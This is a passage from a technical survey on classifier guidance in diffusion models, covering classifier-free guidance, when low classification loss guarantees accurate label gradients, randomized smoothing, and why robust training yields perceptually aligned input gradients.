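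Zhao and Schwing also found that guided samples differed from those of a diffusion model trained with labels. They blame the derivation's assumption that noise is added in the same way whatever the label. But that assumption holds, because the experimenter adds the noise without looking at the label. Training errors and the finite number of steps are more likely causes.

Dhariwal and Nichol got their best results by guiding a diffusion model that already receives the label. Ho and Salimans point out that this is puzzling, because in theory guiding an unlabelled model with scale w + 1 gives the same result as guiding a labelled one with scale w. Errors in the classifier may also explain this difference, since guiding the labelled model relies less on the classifier's gradient. Sahu and colleagues proved that this gradient can be inaccurate even when the classification loss is small.

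### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans read the identity backwards. If a label gradient is a difference of two denoisers, then two denoisers can replace the classifier. They trained a single network to denoise images with their labels, and replaced the label with a blank in a random 10% or 20% of cases, so that the network also learned to denoise without one. To generate an image, they used the estimate

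D(x, y) + w [D(x, y) − D(x)]

where D(x, y) is the network's output with the label, D(x) is its output without it, and w is the guidance strength. For exact denoisers, the bracket equals σ² times the label gradient of an implicit classifier, whose probability for y is proportional to p_σ(x|y) p(y)/p_σ(x). Nobody has trained this classifier. It follows from the two denoisers by Bayes' rule.

On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, weak guidance (w = 0.1) improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 1.80 to 1.55 and the Inception Score from 53.7 to 66.1. Strong guidance (w = 4) raised the Inception Score to 260.2 but worsened the Fréchet distance to 26.2, because the images became less varied. Classifier guidance involves a similar trade-off, and Ho and Salimans had wondered whether its high Inception Scores came from adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Their method gets high scores without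 using a classifier gradient, so such attacks are not necessary.

With trained networks, the bracket need not be the gradient of any classifier, because a denoising network's output is not constrained to be the gradient of a function. Experiments are needed to tell whether it still carries the right information about labels. In *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) tested the implicit classifiers of two diffusion models on 300 held-out photographs from ten ImageNet classes. As they added noise to each photograph, they computed how well the model's predictions for each class matched it, then chose the label with the highest implied probability.

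At strong noise, accuracy was no better than chance. It rose steeply as the noise level σ, measured in the compressed image codes that these models use, fell from about 10 to 1, and it peaked at 91% for one model and 89% for the other. A linear classifier trained on the clean codes reached only 41% and 38%. At σ = 0.01, accuracy fell to 87% and 86%. With exact denoisers, it could not fall as the noise decreased, because a less noisy image contains at least as much information about its label, so the models or the estimates must be less accurate there.

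The result is good evidence that class-conditional denoisers contain a working classifier, but weaker evidence about guidance. Comparing two labels for the same image cancels the unconditional estimate D(x), so the accuracy would be the same even if D(x) were badly wrong. The test also checks only which label has the highest probability, while guidance uses the gradient of that probability.

*Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference of denoisers, as a training signal that helps a faster image generator match its pictures to their text descriptions.

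### Why strong guidance does not sample a reweighted density

At each noise level σ, guidance with strength w follows the score of a density proportional to p_σ(x|y) p_σ(y|x)^w. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that the finished images do not follow the σ = 0 version of this density under either of two standard samplers.

The reason is that the guided densities fail the condition on noise levels that a coherent prior has to meet. Suppose that all the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3, and that half of them belong to a class with mean 0 and variance 1. With w = 1, the guided density is proportional to p_σ(x|y)²/p_σ(x). Without noise, this is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2/1 − 1/3) = 0.6. Adding noise of variance 1 to it would give a variance of 1.6, but the guided density at σ = 1 has variance 1/(2/2 − 1/4), about 1.33. The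 guided densities at different noise levels are therefore not noised versions of the same distribution, so a sampler that moves from one level to the next does not end up at the reweighted density.

Metzer and colleagues measured the gap for images of zebras. At a guidance strength of 2, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the sampler's distribution from the model's ordinary distribution of zebras was at least 10.1 nats. The reweighted density achieves the same average gain in the label's log probability with a divergence of 3.9 nats.

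### As the noise goes to zero

Because the identity divides by σ², label gradients can grow without bound as the noise disappears, depending on the data and the input. In the running example, the label gradient at x = 0 is 2/(1 + σ²), which approaches 2 as σ goes to 0. It stays bounded because the classes overlap, so the difference between the denoisers shrinks as fast as σ² does.

Photographs of horses and zebras hardly overlap, and a more suitable toy example has every clean positive input at exactly +2 and every clean negative input at −2. A denoiser given the class then returns +2 for the positive class and −2 for the negative class, whatever the noisy input. The label gradient of the positive class is (4/σ²) p(−|x).

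| Noise level σ | Label gradient on the boundary, x = 0 | Label gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

On the boundary, the gradient grows without limit as the noise vanishes. At x = 2, where the clean data lie, it is largest at intermediate noise. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general intuition. At low noise the label is already clear, so a small change to the image hardly affects the label's probability. At high noise the image contains almost no information about the label.

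Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude instead, in *C²FG*, that the difference between the scores with and without the label steadily shrinks as noise is added. They prove that for data in a bounded region, the two scores differ by at most C/σ² for some constant C. This bound follows from the identity, because both denoised estimates are averages of clean inputs and cannot be further apart than the data are wide. They also measured such a trend in a trained diffusion model.

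However, the difference need not shrink when its upper bound does, as the last column of the table shows. The measured trend may be real for detailed images, where a label can still affect fine texture at low noise. It may also come partly from network error, because an error of 0.001 in a denoised estimate becomes an error of 10 in the score at σ = 0.01. Gao and colleagues themselves consider score estimates near zero noise unreliable.

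Thiry and Guth connect this limit to adversarial attacks. They argue that a robust classifier needs small adversarial gradients, so the matching denoiser must mostly ignore a label that contradicts a nearly clean image. For example, it should still return a horse when given a nearly clean photograph of a horse with the label "zebra".

Small gradients of the log probability help against attacks, but the example with two points shows that a classifier can be robust without them. At x = 2 and σ = 0.1, the gradient for the wrong label is about −400, because an exact denoiser given the label "negative" has to return −2. But the wrong label's log probability there is about −800, so even with a slope this steep, an attacker must move the input all the way to 0 to change the decision.

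### Averaging a classifier over noise

One can also add noise when using a classifier instead of when training it. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results, for example by averaging the class probabilities. SmoothGrad, a method for making maps of important pixels less grainy, averages the input gradients over noisy copies. The two are closely related, because the average of a function's gradients over added noise is the gradient of its average:

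E[∇f(x + σε)] = ∇E[f(x + σε)]

If f is a class probability, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the smoothed classifier. If f is a log probability, it gives the gradient of the average log probability, which differs from the log of the average probability.

Averaging a classifier of clean inputs over noise is not equivalent to training it on noise. An ideal classifier of noisy inputs also averages the clean probabilities, but over the clean inputs that could have produced x:

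p_σ(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x₀) p(x₀|x) dx₀

The weights p(x₀|x) depend on the data as well as the noise. Smoothing replaces them with the Gaussian density of the noise around x, as if all clean inputs were equally common. In the running example at x = 1 and σ = 1, smoothing the ideal clean classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.82, while the ideal classifier of noisy inputs gives 0.88. The second probability is higher because an input at 1 probably started near the positive mean and was moved left by the noise.

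The difference is larger for photographs because it involves different kinds of image. The clean inputs that could have produced a noisy image are photographs, whereas adding noise to a photograph produces grainy images, which an ordinary classifier was not trained on. The smoothed gradients of such a classifier therefore do not have the denoising interpretation.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of a photograph suits a classifier trained only at noise level σ, because copies with fresh noise of that size are typical inputs for it and the clean photograph is not. At each copy, the ideal classifier's label gradient is exactly a difference of two denoisers, so the average over copies gives the average detail that the label adds.

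Smoothing also limits how sensitive any classifier can be. Moving the derivative from the classifier to the Gaussian gives

∇E[p(y|x + σε)] = E[ε p(y|x + σε)] / σ

Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the length of this gradient is at most about 0.4/σ, however erratic the original classifier is. Thiry and Guth cite proofs that, with smoothing, robustness to added noise guarantees robustness to adversarial changes. They stress that the noise must be added at test time as well as in training, and link this to the label gradient becoming unstable as σ goes to zero.

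## When a low classification loss guarantees accurate gradients

The label gradient equals a difference of two denoisers only if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. A trained classifier's probabilities are approximately right. Its loss indicates how close they are to the correct probabilities, but doesn't compare their slopes.

Sahu and colleagues showed that the gradient can be badly wrong despite a low loss, but they also proved that a low loss guarantees an accurate gradient if the classifier is smooth enough.

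### A ripple that hardly changes the loss

Their counterexample starts from the true probability of a label and multiplies it by a ripple along the first coordinate of the input, x₁:

p̂(y|x) = p(y|x) [1 + δ sin(n x₁)]

Here δ is the height of the ripple and n is its frequency. They rescale the probabilities of the other labels so that the total stays one, and they leave out the region where p(y|x) is close to one. Taking the logarithm and differentiating shows that the ripple changes the label gradient by

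δn cos(n x₁) / [1 + δ sin(n x₁)]

in the direction of x₁. The gradient error is thus about δn in size, while the error in the probability is at most δ, whatever the frequency. If the ripple becomes lower and finer at the same time, the loss can approach its minimum while the gradient gets no better.

Sahu and colleagues tried this with 50-dimensional Gaussian inputs and a label whose true probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 along x₁. In the table, the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, which is the part of the expected loss that a better classifier could remove. The squared gradient error is the squared distance between the classifier's label gradient and the true one, averaged over inputs of the class.

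| Ripple height δ | Frequency n | Divergence | Squared gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 10 | 0.002 | 0.343 |
| 1/n | 1,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.343 |
| 1/√n | 10 | 0.02 | about 4 |
| 1/√n | 1,000 | 0.002 | about 300 |

With δ = 1/n, the divergence falls by a factor of 10,000 but the gradient does not improve. Its error of 0.343 is large for this problem, since a classifier with a gradient of zero everywhere would have an error of only about 0.18, because the true gradient is small. With δ = 1/√n, the gradient becomes less accurate as the probabilities improve. The divergence in the last row is the published figure, but it is probably ten times too high. The divergence of a small ripple is proportional to δ², which fits the other three rows and would give 0.0002 here.

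The problem also arises when labels are certain, as they nearly are for most photographs. Sahu and colleagues remark that it does not, on the grounds that any change to the probabilities would make the divergence infinite. But a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 has a divergence of only −log 0.99, or about 0.01. If it instead gives the correct label a probability of 1 − δ[1 + sin(n x₁)]/2, the divergence is about δ/2 and the squared gradient error is about δ²n²/8. With δ = 1/n, the divergence vanishes as n grows, but the squared gradient error stays at about 1/8.

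### What smoothness adds

The true probabilities of noisy inputs can't fluctuate over arbitrarily short distances, because the noise blurs them. As with Gao and colleagues' bound, if all clean inputs lie within a distance R of the origin, the true label gradient is never longer than 2R/σ². The sum of its derivatives, one for each coordinate, is at most R²/σ⁴ in absolute value.

The positive theorem requires the classifier to be about as smooth as this. In plain words, its assumptions are:

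1. The clean data lie in a bounded region, as images do when their pixel values have a fixed range.
2. The classifier's log probability for the label is twice differentiable, and its derivatives stay within about twice the limits that hold for the true one.
3. Except on rare inputs, the label gradient is at most of order √d/σ, where d is the number of input dimensions, and the sum of its derivatives is at most of order d/σ².
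4. The label has a positive share p(y) of the data, and the divergence at noise level σ is at most ε², with ε small compared with p(y).

Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared gradient error is then at most a constant times

dε / (σ² p(y))

The proof uses integration by parts, as score matching does. Let u(x) be the true log probability of the label minus the classifier's. Then, averaging over noisy inputs of the class,

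E‖∇u‖² = −E[ u (∇ log p_σ(x|y)·∇u + Σ_i ∂²u/∂x_i²) ]

The left side is the squared gradient error. On the right, a small divergence keeps the average size of u to order ε/p(y). The smoothness assumptions keep the expression in the inner brackets to order d/σ² on all but rare inputs, and multiplying these two factors gives the bound. With a ripple of height 1/n, u shrinks like 1/n but its second derivative grows like n, so their product does not shrink.

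The divergence is ε², but the bound scales with ε, so making the guaranteed squared gradient error ten times smaller requires making the divergence a hundred times smaller. Sahu and colleagues show that no better rate is possible under these assumptions. In their example, the labels are coin flips independent of the input, so the true label gradient is zero. The classifier's log odds are 2ε sin(x/√ε), which satisfies every assumption. Its divergence is about ε²/4 and its squared gradient error is about ε/2, or 0.000025 and 0.005 when ε = 0.01.

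The theorem explains why smoothness matters, but it can't certify the gradients of an ImageNet classifier. Its error bound is informative only if it is smaller than the mean square of the true label gradient, which *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves is at most d/σ². For one of 1,000 equally common classes, the error bound falls below this ceiling only when the divergence is below one millionth, even with the unknown constant set to one and the logarithms ignored. Real label gradients may be far smaller than the ceiling, which would make the requirement even stricter.

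Sahu and colleagues also extend the result to classifier guidance. Their bound on the sampling error includes the gradient error, summed over the diffusion steps and multiplied by the square of the guidance strength. Strong guidance can therefore amplify a gradient error that would do little harm at ordinary strength.

### Tests of the theorem

The first test used two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions, with means at −2 and +2 along one coordinate. Sahu and colleagues drew between 200 and 5,000 examples, fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to them, and used Bayes' rule to turn the mixture into a classifier. Over 20 repetitions, the divergence and the squared gradient error fell at similar rates as the sample grew. The theorem allows the gradient error to fall more slowly, at the rate of the square root of the divergence.

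This was an easy case because the fitted model had the same form as the true one. A few means and variances determined both its values and its slopes, so it could not contain a ripple. The mixture was also fitted as a density rather than by minimising the cross-entropy.

Neural networks are more flexible, and Sahu and colleagues note that typical deep classifiers may not satisfy the third assumption. They therefore compared two networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in their activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions applied between layers. One used smooth functions (GELU and tanh), and the other used functions with corners (ReLU and Hardtanh), where the gradient jumps.

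After 500 passes through the noisy training images, the two networks classified almost equally well. The smooth network had an accuracy of 86.7% and a loss of 0.4013, compared with 86.1% and 0.4018 for the other network. But the smooth network had much smaller gradients and second derivatives. When each network guided a diffusion model, a separate classifier recognised the intended digit more often in the images guided by the smooth network.

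So the loss did not predict which network would guide better. But the comparison involves only one pair of networks, and nobody knows the true label gradient for handwritten digits. The smooth network's gradients may have been more accurate, or they may have disturbed the diffusion model less just because they were smaller.

### The gradient error of trained networks

The counterexample leaves open whether ordinary training produces anything like the ripple. *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-Based Data Generation* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) investigated this with a toy dataset of points in the plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When Gaussian noise is added to a known set of points, one can compute the true scores exactly and compare them with a network's.

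When a classifier was trained with cross-entropy, its loss fell steadily while its gradient error rose, on average over five runs. At the end of the main experiment, the classifier's label gradients were off by an average distance of 0.19 for one class and 0.18 for the other.

This is direct evidence that better probabilities can come with worse gradients in ordinary training. But Chao and colleagues averaged the error evenly over the whole plotted area, including regions with hardly any data. These regions barely affect the loss, and the theorem doesn't cover them because it averages over inputs of the class. Part of the error may therefore lie where neither the loss nor the theorem applies. That error still matters for sampling, because a sampler that starts from noise or takes a wrong step can pass through these regions.

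Multiplying the label gradient by a constant, as users of classifier guidance often do, raised the average error to about 2.7. This is expected because the scaled gradient is no longer meant to approximate the score of the class.

### Training the gradient as well as the probabilities

If the gradient is what one needs, one can put it in the loss. The obvious loss is the squared distance between the classifier's label gradient and the true one, but nobody knows the true one for real data. Chao and colleagues solved this in the way that Vincent had solved it for scores. The label gradient plus the score of all the data should equal the score of the class, and one can learn the latter from the noise that was added. Their denoising likelihood score matching loss is

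½ E‖∇ log p̂(y|x) + s(x) − (x₀ − x)/σ²‖²

where s is a score network that they have already trained on all the data and now keep fixed. If s is exact, this loss differs from the obvious one only by a constant.

On the crescents, training with this loss and cross-entropy together reduced the error of the label gradient from about 0.19 to 0.05. The resulting class scores were nearly as accurate as those of score networks trained separately for each class. This loss alone also gave good gradients, but the classifier's probabilities did not improve steadily, so Chao and colleagues kept cross-entropy to stabilise training.

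The loss also helped with the real photographs in CIFAR-10, where it improved the Fréchet Inception Distance of guided samples from 4.10 to 2.25. To measure how well the generated images represent their classes, Chao and colleagues trained a new classifier only on those images and tested it on real photographs. The accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. Scaling up the ordinary classifier's gradient instead raised the accuracy to 46% but worsened the Fréchet distance to 12.48, because the images became less varied.

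The method is limited when s is inaccurate, because the classifier learns what must be added to s to get the score of the class, and so partly learns to correct the score network's mistakes. This helps generate images, but the gradient then no longer describes only the labels.

A simpler remedy, which requires no score network, is to penalise roughness. *Sobolev Regularized Score Difference Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests this on three pairs of two-dimensional distributions whose log density ratio has a known gradient. Small networks learned to tell the distributions in each pair apart, with or without a penalty on their derivatives. The penalty reduced the squared gradient error at every training-set size, and by more than half with 20 examples. These results agree with the theorem.

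### Telling real images from generated ones

Overfitting is a more familiar source of bad gradients than a ripple. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) studies overfitting in discriminators, which are classifiers that distinguish real images from a diffusion model's images at every noise level. A discriminator's ideal logit is the log ratio of the real density to the model's density, so adding the discriminator's logit gradient to the model's score should correct the model's errors.

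The better the diffusion model is, the more its generated images overlap with real ones. A discriminator that memorises its training set must then give very different logits to nearby real and generated examples, so its gradients between them are large. For one-dimensional data, Verine and colleagues prove that if a discriminator fits every example with a loss below some small value, its squared gradient error grows at least in proportion to the number of examples. The error also grows as the discriminator becomes more confident.

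A held-out test set can expose a memorising discriminator. A discriminator that is confident about overlapping distributions will often be confidently wrong on new examples, so its test loss will be high. A fine enough ripple, however, hardly changes the loss on any data. Verine and colleagues also prove a version of the ripple result, in which a discriminator close to the best one makes the corrected model arbitrarily bad.

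To fix this, they use the same form of loss as Chao and colleagues, also combined with cross-entropy, but with the diffusion model in place of s. The table gives the Fréchet distances from both papers (lower is better).

| Images | Study | Classifier trained with cross-entropy alone | Classifier trained with both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Chao and colleagues | 4.10 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Chao and colleagues | 4.52 | 3.86 |
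| CIFAR-10 | Verine and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| Human faces | Verine and colleagues | 2.42 | 2.41 |
| Animal faces | Verine and colleagues | 2.47 | 2.44 |

The gains for discriminators are tiny, and each training step took about four times as long and used three to four times the memory. The supposedly unreliable gradients of discriminators trained with cross-entropy alone still improved the same diffusion model on each of the last three datasets, where it scored 1.96, 2.54 and 2.57 without a discriminator. Little of what the theorems show can go wrong did so in these experiments. Verine and colleagues trained only the last layers of their discriminators, about 3 million parameters out of 50 to 68 million, which may have prevented the worst overfitting.

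### One classifier or two score networks

When a classifier's gradient is inaccurate, switching to another method makes sense only if that method does better. The obvious alternative is to train one score network on a class and another on all the data, then subtract the second's output from the first's. Yu and colleagues compared this with differentiating a classifier, using sets of points blurred with Gaussian noise. They trained the classifier to distinguish inputs paired with their true labels from inputs paired with random labels. Its ideal logit is log p(x|y) − log p(x), whose gradient is the label gradient.

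Over ten runs, the classifier's gradient had an average relative error of 0.41. The difference of the two score networks had a relative error of 2.61, which is worse than the error of 1 from an estimate of zero. When Yu and colleagues used each estimate to compute how a generator's parameters should change, the error was 0.28 with the classifier and 6.23 with the score networks.

The likely reason is that both scores are large and mostly the same, with only a small part of each depending on the label. Separately trained networks make different errors, which remain after the subtraction and can easily be larger than the small difference between the scores. A classifier never has to learn the part the scores share. Classifier-free guidance also subtracts two estimates, but both come from a single network, so some of their errors may cancel. The experiment does not cover that case.

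An error of 0.41 is still large, even on such simple data. Yu and colleagues warn that accurate classification "need not yield accurate gradients".

### Stability from one noise level to the next

No one can compute the true label gradient for photographs, but one can check whether a classifier's gradients are at least stable. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small image network to recognise whether a face in the CelebA collection is female. They trained one copy only on clean photographs and the other, which they call robust, on photographs with every noise level that a diffusion model uses over 400 steps.

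The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to chance before step 100 of the 400 noise steps. To measure stability, Vaeth and colleagues took the same photograph with the same noise pattern at two neighbouring steps and divided the change in the logit gradient by the distance between the two images. By this measure, the ordinary classifier was far less stable than the one trained on noisy images. When they used the ordinary classifier to guide a diffusion model directly, it pushed the images so far off course that the model produced no usable samples.

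They then gave the ordinary classifier a denoised estimate of each image instead of the noisy image, and differentiated through both the denoiser and the classifier. This restored most of the accuracy and made the gradients much more stable, though not as stable as those of the classifier trained on noise. Averaging the gradients over many successive steps removed most of the remaining difference.

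Gradients can be stable without being informative, though Vaeth and colleagues treat stable gradients as informative. If a classifier had the same gradient at every input, that gradient would be perfectly stable but useless for guidance. Averaging gradients over steps also makes them more stable, whether or not they point in the right direction.

The samples are better evidence, but they do not show that the classifier's own gradients were accurate. With denoising and averaging, the ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model to images whose Fréchet distance from real photographs of women was 13.9, better than the classifier trained on noise achieved at any guidance strength tested. However, these gradients had passed through the diffusion model's denoiser, which had learned separately what faces look like.

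## Why robust training makes input gradients resemble the data score

Training a classifier on noisy images makes its input gradients more stable and makes them look more like the object in the picture. Training it to resist adversarial attacks also makes them look more like the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, 2023) credit this observation to Tsipras and colleagues, who reported in 2019 that the input gradients of attack-resistant networks were "significantly more human-aligned" than those of ordinary ones.

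Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing as with training against attacks. In both cases, changing an image to raise the output for a chosen class makes it resemble that class. Perceptually aligned gradients, as they called them, may therefore be a general property of robust classifiers.

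"Perceptually aligned" describes how a gradient looks to people. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) notes that this alignment has no standard measure and that no single gradient is the correct one, because there are many ways to make an image look more like a dog. The score has exactly one correct value at each input, so a gradient can look like a dog and still be far from the score of dog photographs.

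### How to train a robust classifier

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L is the cross-entropy loss, δ is the change to the image and ε is the largest change allowed. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so each training step approximates it:

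1. Start from a training image, with δ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Add a multiple of ∇L to δ, and shrink δ back to length ε if it has become longer.
3. Repeat this a few times, recomputing the gradient each time.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on x + δ, with the original label.

Steps 2 and 3 are an attack called projected gradient descent. For the robust CIFAR-10 network that Santurkar and colleagues released, the attack took 7 steps of length 0.1 and could change an image by at most 0.5 in total.

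The gradient of the loss, ∇L(x), is the negative of the correct class's label gradient. For a small change δ, L(x + δ) is about L(x) + δ·∇L(x). Among changes of length at most ε, the one that points along ∇L(x) raises the loss most, to about L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖. Weak adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the label gradient.

A second method adds such a penalty directly, by minimising L + λ‖∇f‖², where f is the network's output and λ sets the penalty's strength. A third method penalises the squared change in the output when one adds random noise of variance σ² to the input. For small noise, that change averages σ²‖∇f‖², so this is nearly the same penalty.

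All these methods restrain the gradient equally in every direction of pixel space, and none includes a model of images, so it is odd that the resulting gradients show the shapes of objects.

Adversarial training leaves the implied density as undetermined as ordinary training does. Adding the same function to all the logits doesn't change the label gradient, which is the only gradient the attack uses, so the attacked images and their losses stay the same. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* argues, to the contrary, that adversarial training also removes shift freedom because the attack depends on the network's gradients.

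### Fitting the implied density on purpose

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that input gradients look structured to the extent that the implied density matches the real one. They tested this by training networks whose implied densities should match the data better or worse than usual, using the 18-layer ResNet and the CIFAR-100 photographs from their noise comparison.

To improve the match, they added Hyvärinen's score matching objective to the cross-entropy loss, with the logit gradient of the correct class i as the model's score. The expensive part of the objective is the sum of the logit's second derivatives, which is the trace of its Hessian matrix H. A standard estimate draws random vectors v from a standard Gaussian and averages vᵀHv, but each draw takes two backward passes through the network. Srinivas and Fleuret avoided these passes with a Taylor expansion. If v has standard deviation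 σ in each coordinate, then

f_i(x + v) ≈ f_i(x) + ∇f_i·v + ½vᵀHv

The middle term averages to zero over v, which leaves

trace ≈ (2/σ²) E[f_i(x + v) − f_i(x)]

This takes only one extra forward pass. Up to a factor, the trace is the average change in the logit when one adds noise to the input, so lowering the trace makes noisy copies less probable than the originals under the implied density. However, ∇f_i·v does not cancel exactly in a small sample, and the resulting error grows as σ shrinks.

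Training was unstable at first because a network can push the trace towards minus infinity by placing a sharp peak of density on every training image. A small penalty on the squared trace prevented this. To worsen the match, Srinivas and Fleuret used a method they call anti-score-matching, which raises the trace up to a fixed limit. They also trained a network with a gradient-norm penalty.

They then started from random inputs, climbed the logit of a class and asked a separately trained network to label the results.

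| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Anti-score-matching lowered accuracy by about three points but made most of the generated images unrecognisable. Score matching lowered accuracy by more, yet it made more of the images recognisable. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether following its gradients produces recognisable images. None of the images looked realistic, however, and the test does not measure whether they vary.

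In a second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. The gradients of the score-matched and penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. This suggests that they show which parts of an image matter for the task in general, not only which parts one network uses.

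### Why the penalty did better than score matching

The score matching objective has two terms: the squared slope, which favours a flat density, and the trace of the Hessian, which favours a peak at the data. The gradient-norm penalty keeps only the first. Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised that this penalty produced more recognisable images than the full objective, and left the explanation to future work.

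Tuning is part of the explanation. An appendix reports results for 20 networks trained with different strengths of score matching and of its stabilising penalty. The best one had an accuracy of 75.37% and reached 85.64% recognised images, compared with 80.07% for the gradient-norm penalty. Only one other network beat the gradient-norm penalty, and seven did worse than the ordinary network. The comparison also favours score matching because it sets the best of 20 networks against the single setting reported for the gradient-norm penalty.

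The erratic results suggest that the trace is hard to use in practice. Its estimate is noisy, and it can reward sharp peaks at the training images that do not generalise to other images. The squared slope has neither problem. Combined with cross-entropy, it mainly removes slopes that do not help separate the classes. Recognisable images may need little more than this, in which case they are weak evidence that a network has learned the density of photographs.

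### Insensitivity away from the data surface

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju developed a similar idea into a theory. They assume that images lie on a low-dimensional curved surface within pixel space. They split a small change to an image into a part along the surface, which leads to another plausible image, and a part perpendicular to it, which does not. A classifier has off-manifold robustness if the perpendicular part changes its output less than the part along the surface.

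To quantify this, they divide the average squared change in one output under perpendicular noise by the average squared change under all the noise:

E[f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / E[f(x + u) − f(x)]²

Here u is Gaussian noise and u_off is the part of u perpendicular to the surface. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is about ∇f·u, and the average of its square is σ²‖∇f‖². With only the perpendicular noise, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular part. The ratio is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that comes from its perpendicular part. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 1 perpendicular to it, the ratio is 1/10.

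A classifier is robust to noise that moves inputs off the surface exactly when its gradients lie along the surface. This holds for vanishingly small noise. For larger noise, it holds only if the surface does not curve too much, because the noise could otherwise move an input to another part of the surface.

The equivalence is a useful restatement, but it does not explain why robust training favours one set of directions over another. Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments. The first splits a gradient-norm penalty into a part along the surface and a perpendicular part. Shrinking the part along the surface conflicts with the cross-entropy loss, because the network has to tell apart images that differ in those directions. There are no training images off the surface, so the perpendicular part can shrink without raising the loss. Training should therefore remove the perpendicular part first.

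The other argument concerns linear models. A linear model trained with weight decay has weights that are a weighted sum of the training inputs, so changing an input in a direction perpendicular to all of them does not affect the output.

### Signal and distractor

Some plausible changes to an image don't affect its label. Srinivas and colleagues divide the pixels into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. If cats and dogs appear equally often in front of every kind of background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

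They state that an ideal classifier's gradients lie entirely on the signal. The label gradient is the score of that label's class minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' scores. They assume the score on the distractor pixels is the same for every class, so the subtraction gives zero there.

This requires the distractor to be independent of the label and also, within each class, independent of the signal. For example, the brightness of a background may be unrelated to the kind of animal in front of it, but it shows how strong the light was, which helps to tell a white coat from a grey one. Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1, the distractor d is independent of it, and the signal is s = y + d plus a little noise of variance v. The ideal classifier's log odds are then 2(s − d)/v, so its gradient is as large on the distractor as on the signal.

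To test the idea on images, Srinivas and colleagues placed each MNIST digit in a taller frame, with the letter A randomly above or below it as a distractor. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much a network's output changed. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

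Most image collections do not allow such a test. Srinivas and colleagues note that plain MNIST has no distractor because its background is empty. A collection with many varied classes may not have one either, because backgrounds differ between classes. In those cases the whole image is signal, and their theory predicts only that gradients lie along the data surface.

### Three regimes of robustness

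To measure sensitivity on photographs, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the data surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder gave 128 directions along the surface out of 3,072. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off the surface. The researchers trained 18-layer ResNets with several kinds of robust training and gradually increased its strength.

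They also compared the networks' logit gradients with scores from a diffusion model. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which passes two images through another network and compares the activations. LPIPS agrees well with human judgements of similarity. The results fell into three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the surface | Sensitivity along the surface | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
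|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Moderate | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Very low | Low | Falls steeply | Falls |

The pattern held across the types of robust training, and the input gradients' similarity to the score also rose with robustness on ImageNet. This fits the argument that training first removes the sensitivity it can remove without losing accuracy. The middle regime is named after the ideal, or Bayes optimal, classifier. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that robust training should not aim to exceed that classifier's robustness.

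The earlier example, where every clean input is exactly +2 or −2, shows why too much robustness makes the gradient vanish. If an attacker may move an input by more than 2, every input can reach 0, where no classifier can tell the classes apart. The lowest possible worst-case loss is then log 2, and a classifier achieves it by giving both labels a probability of one half for every input, which makes its gradient zero everywhere.

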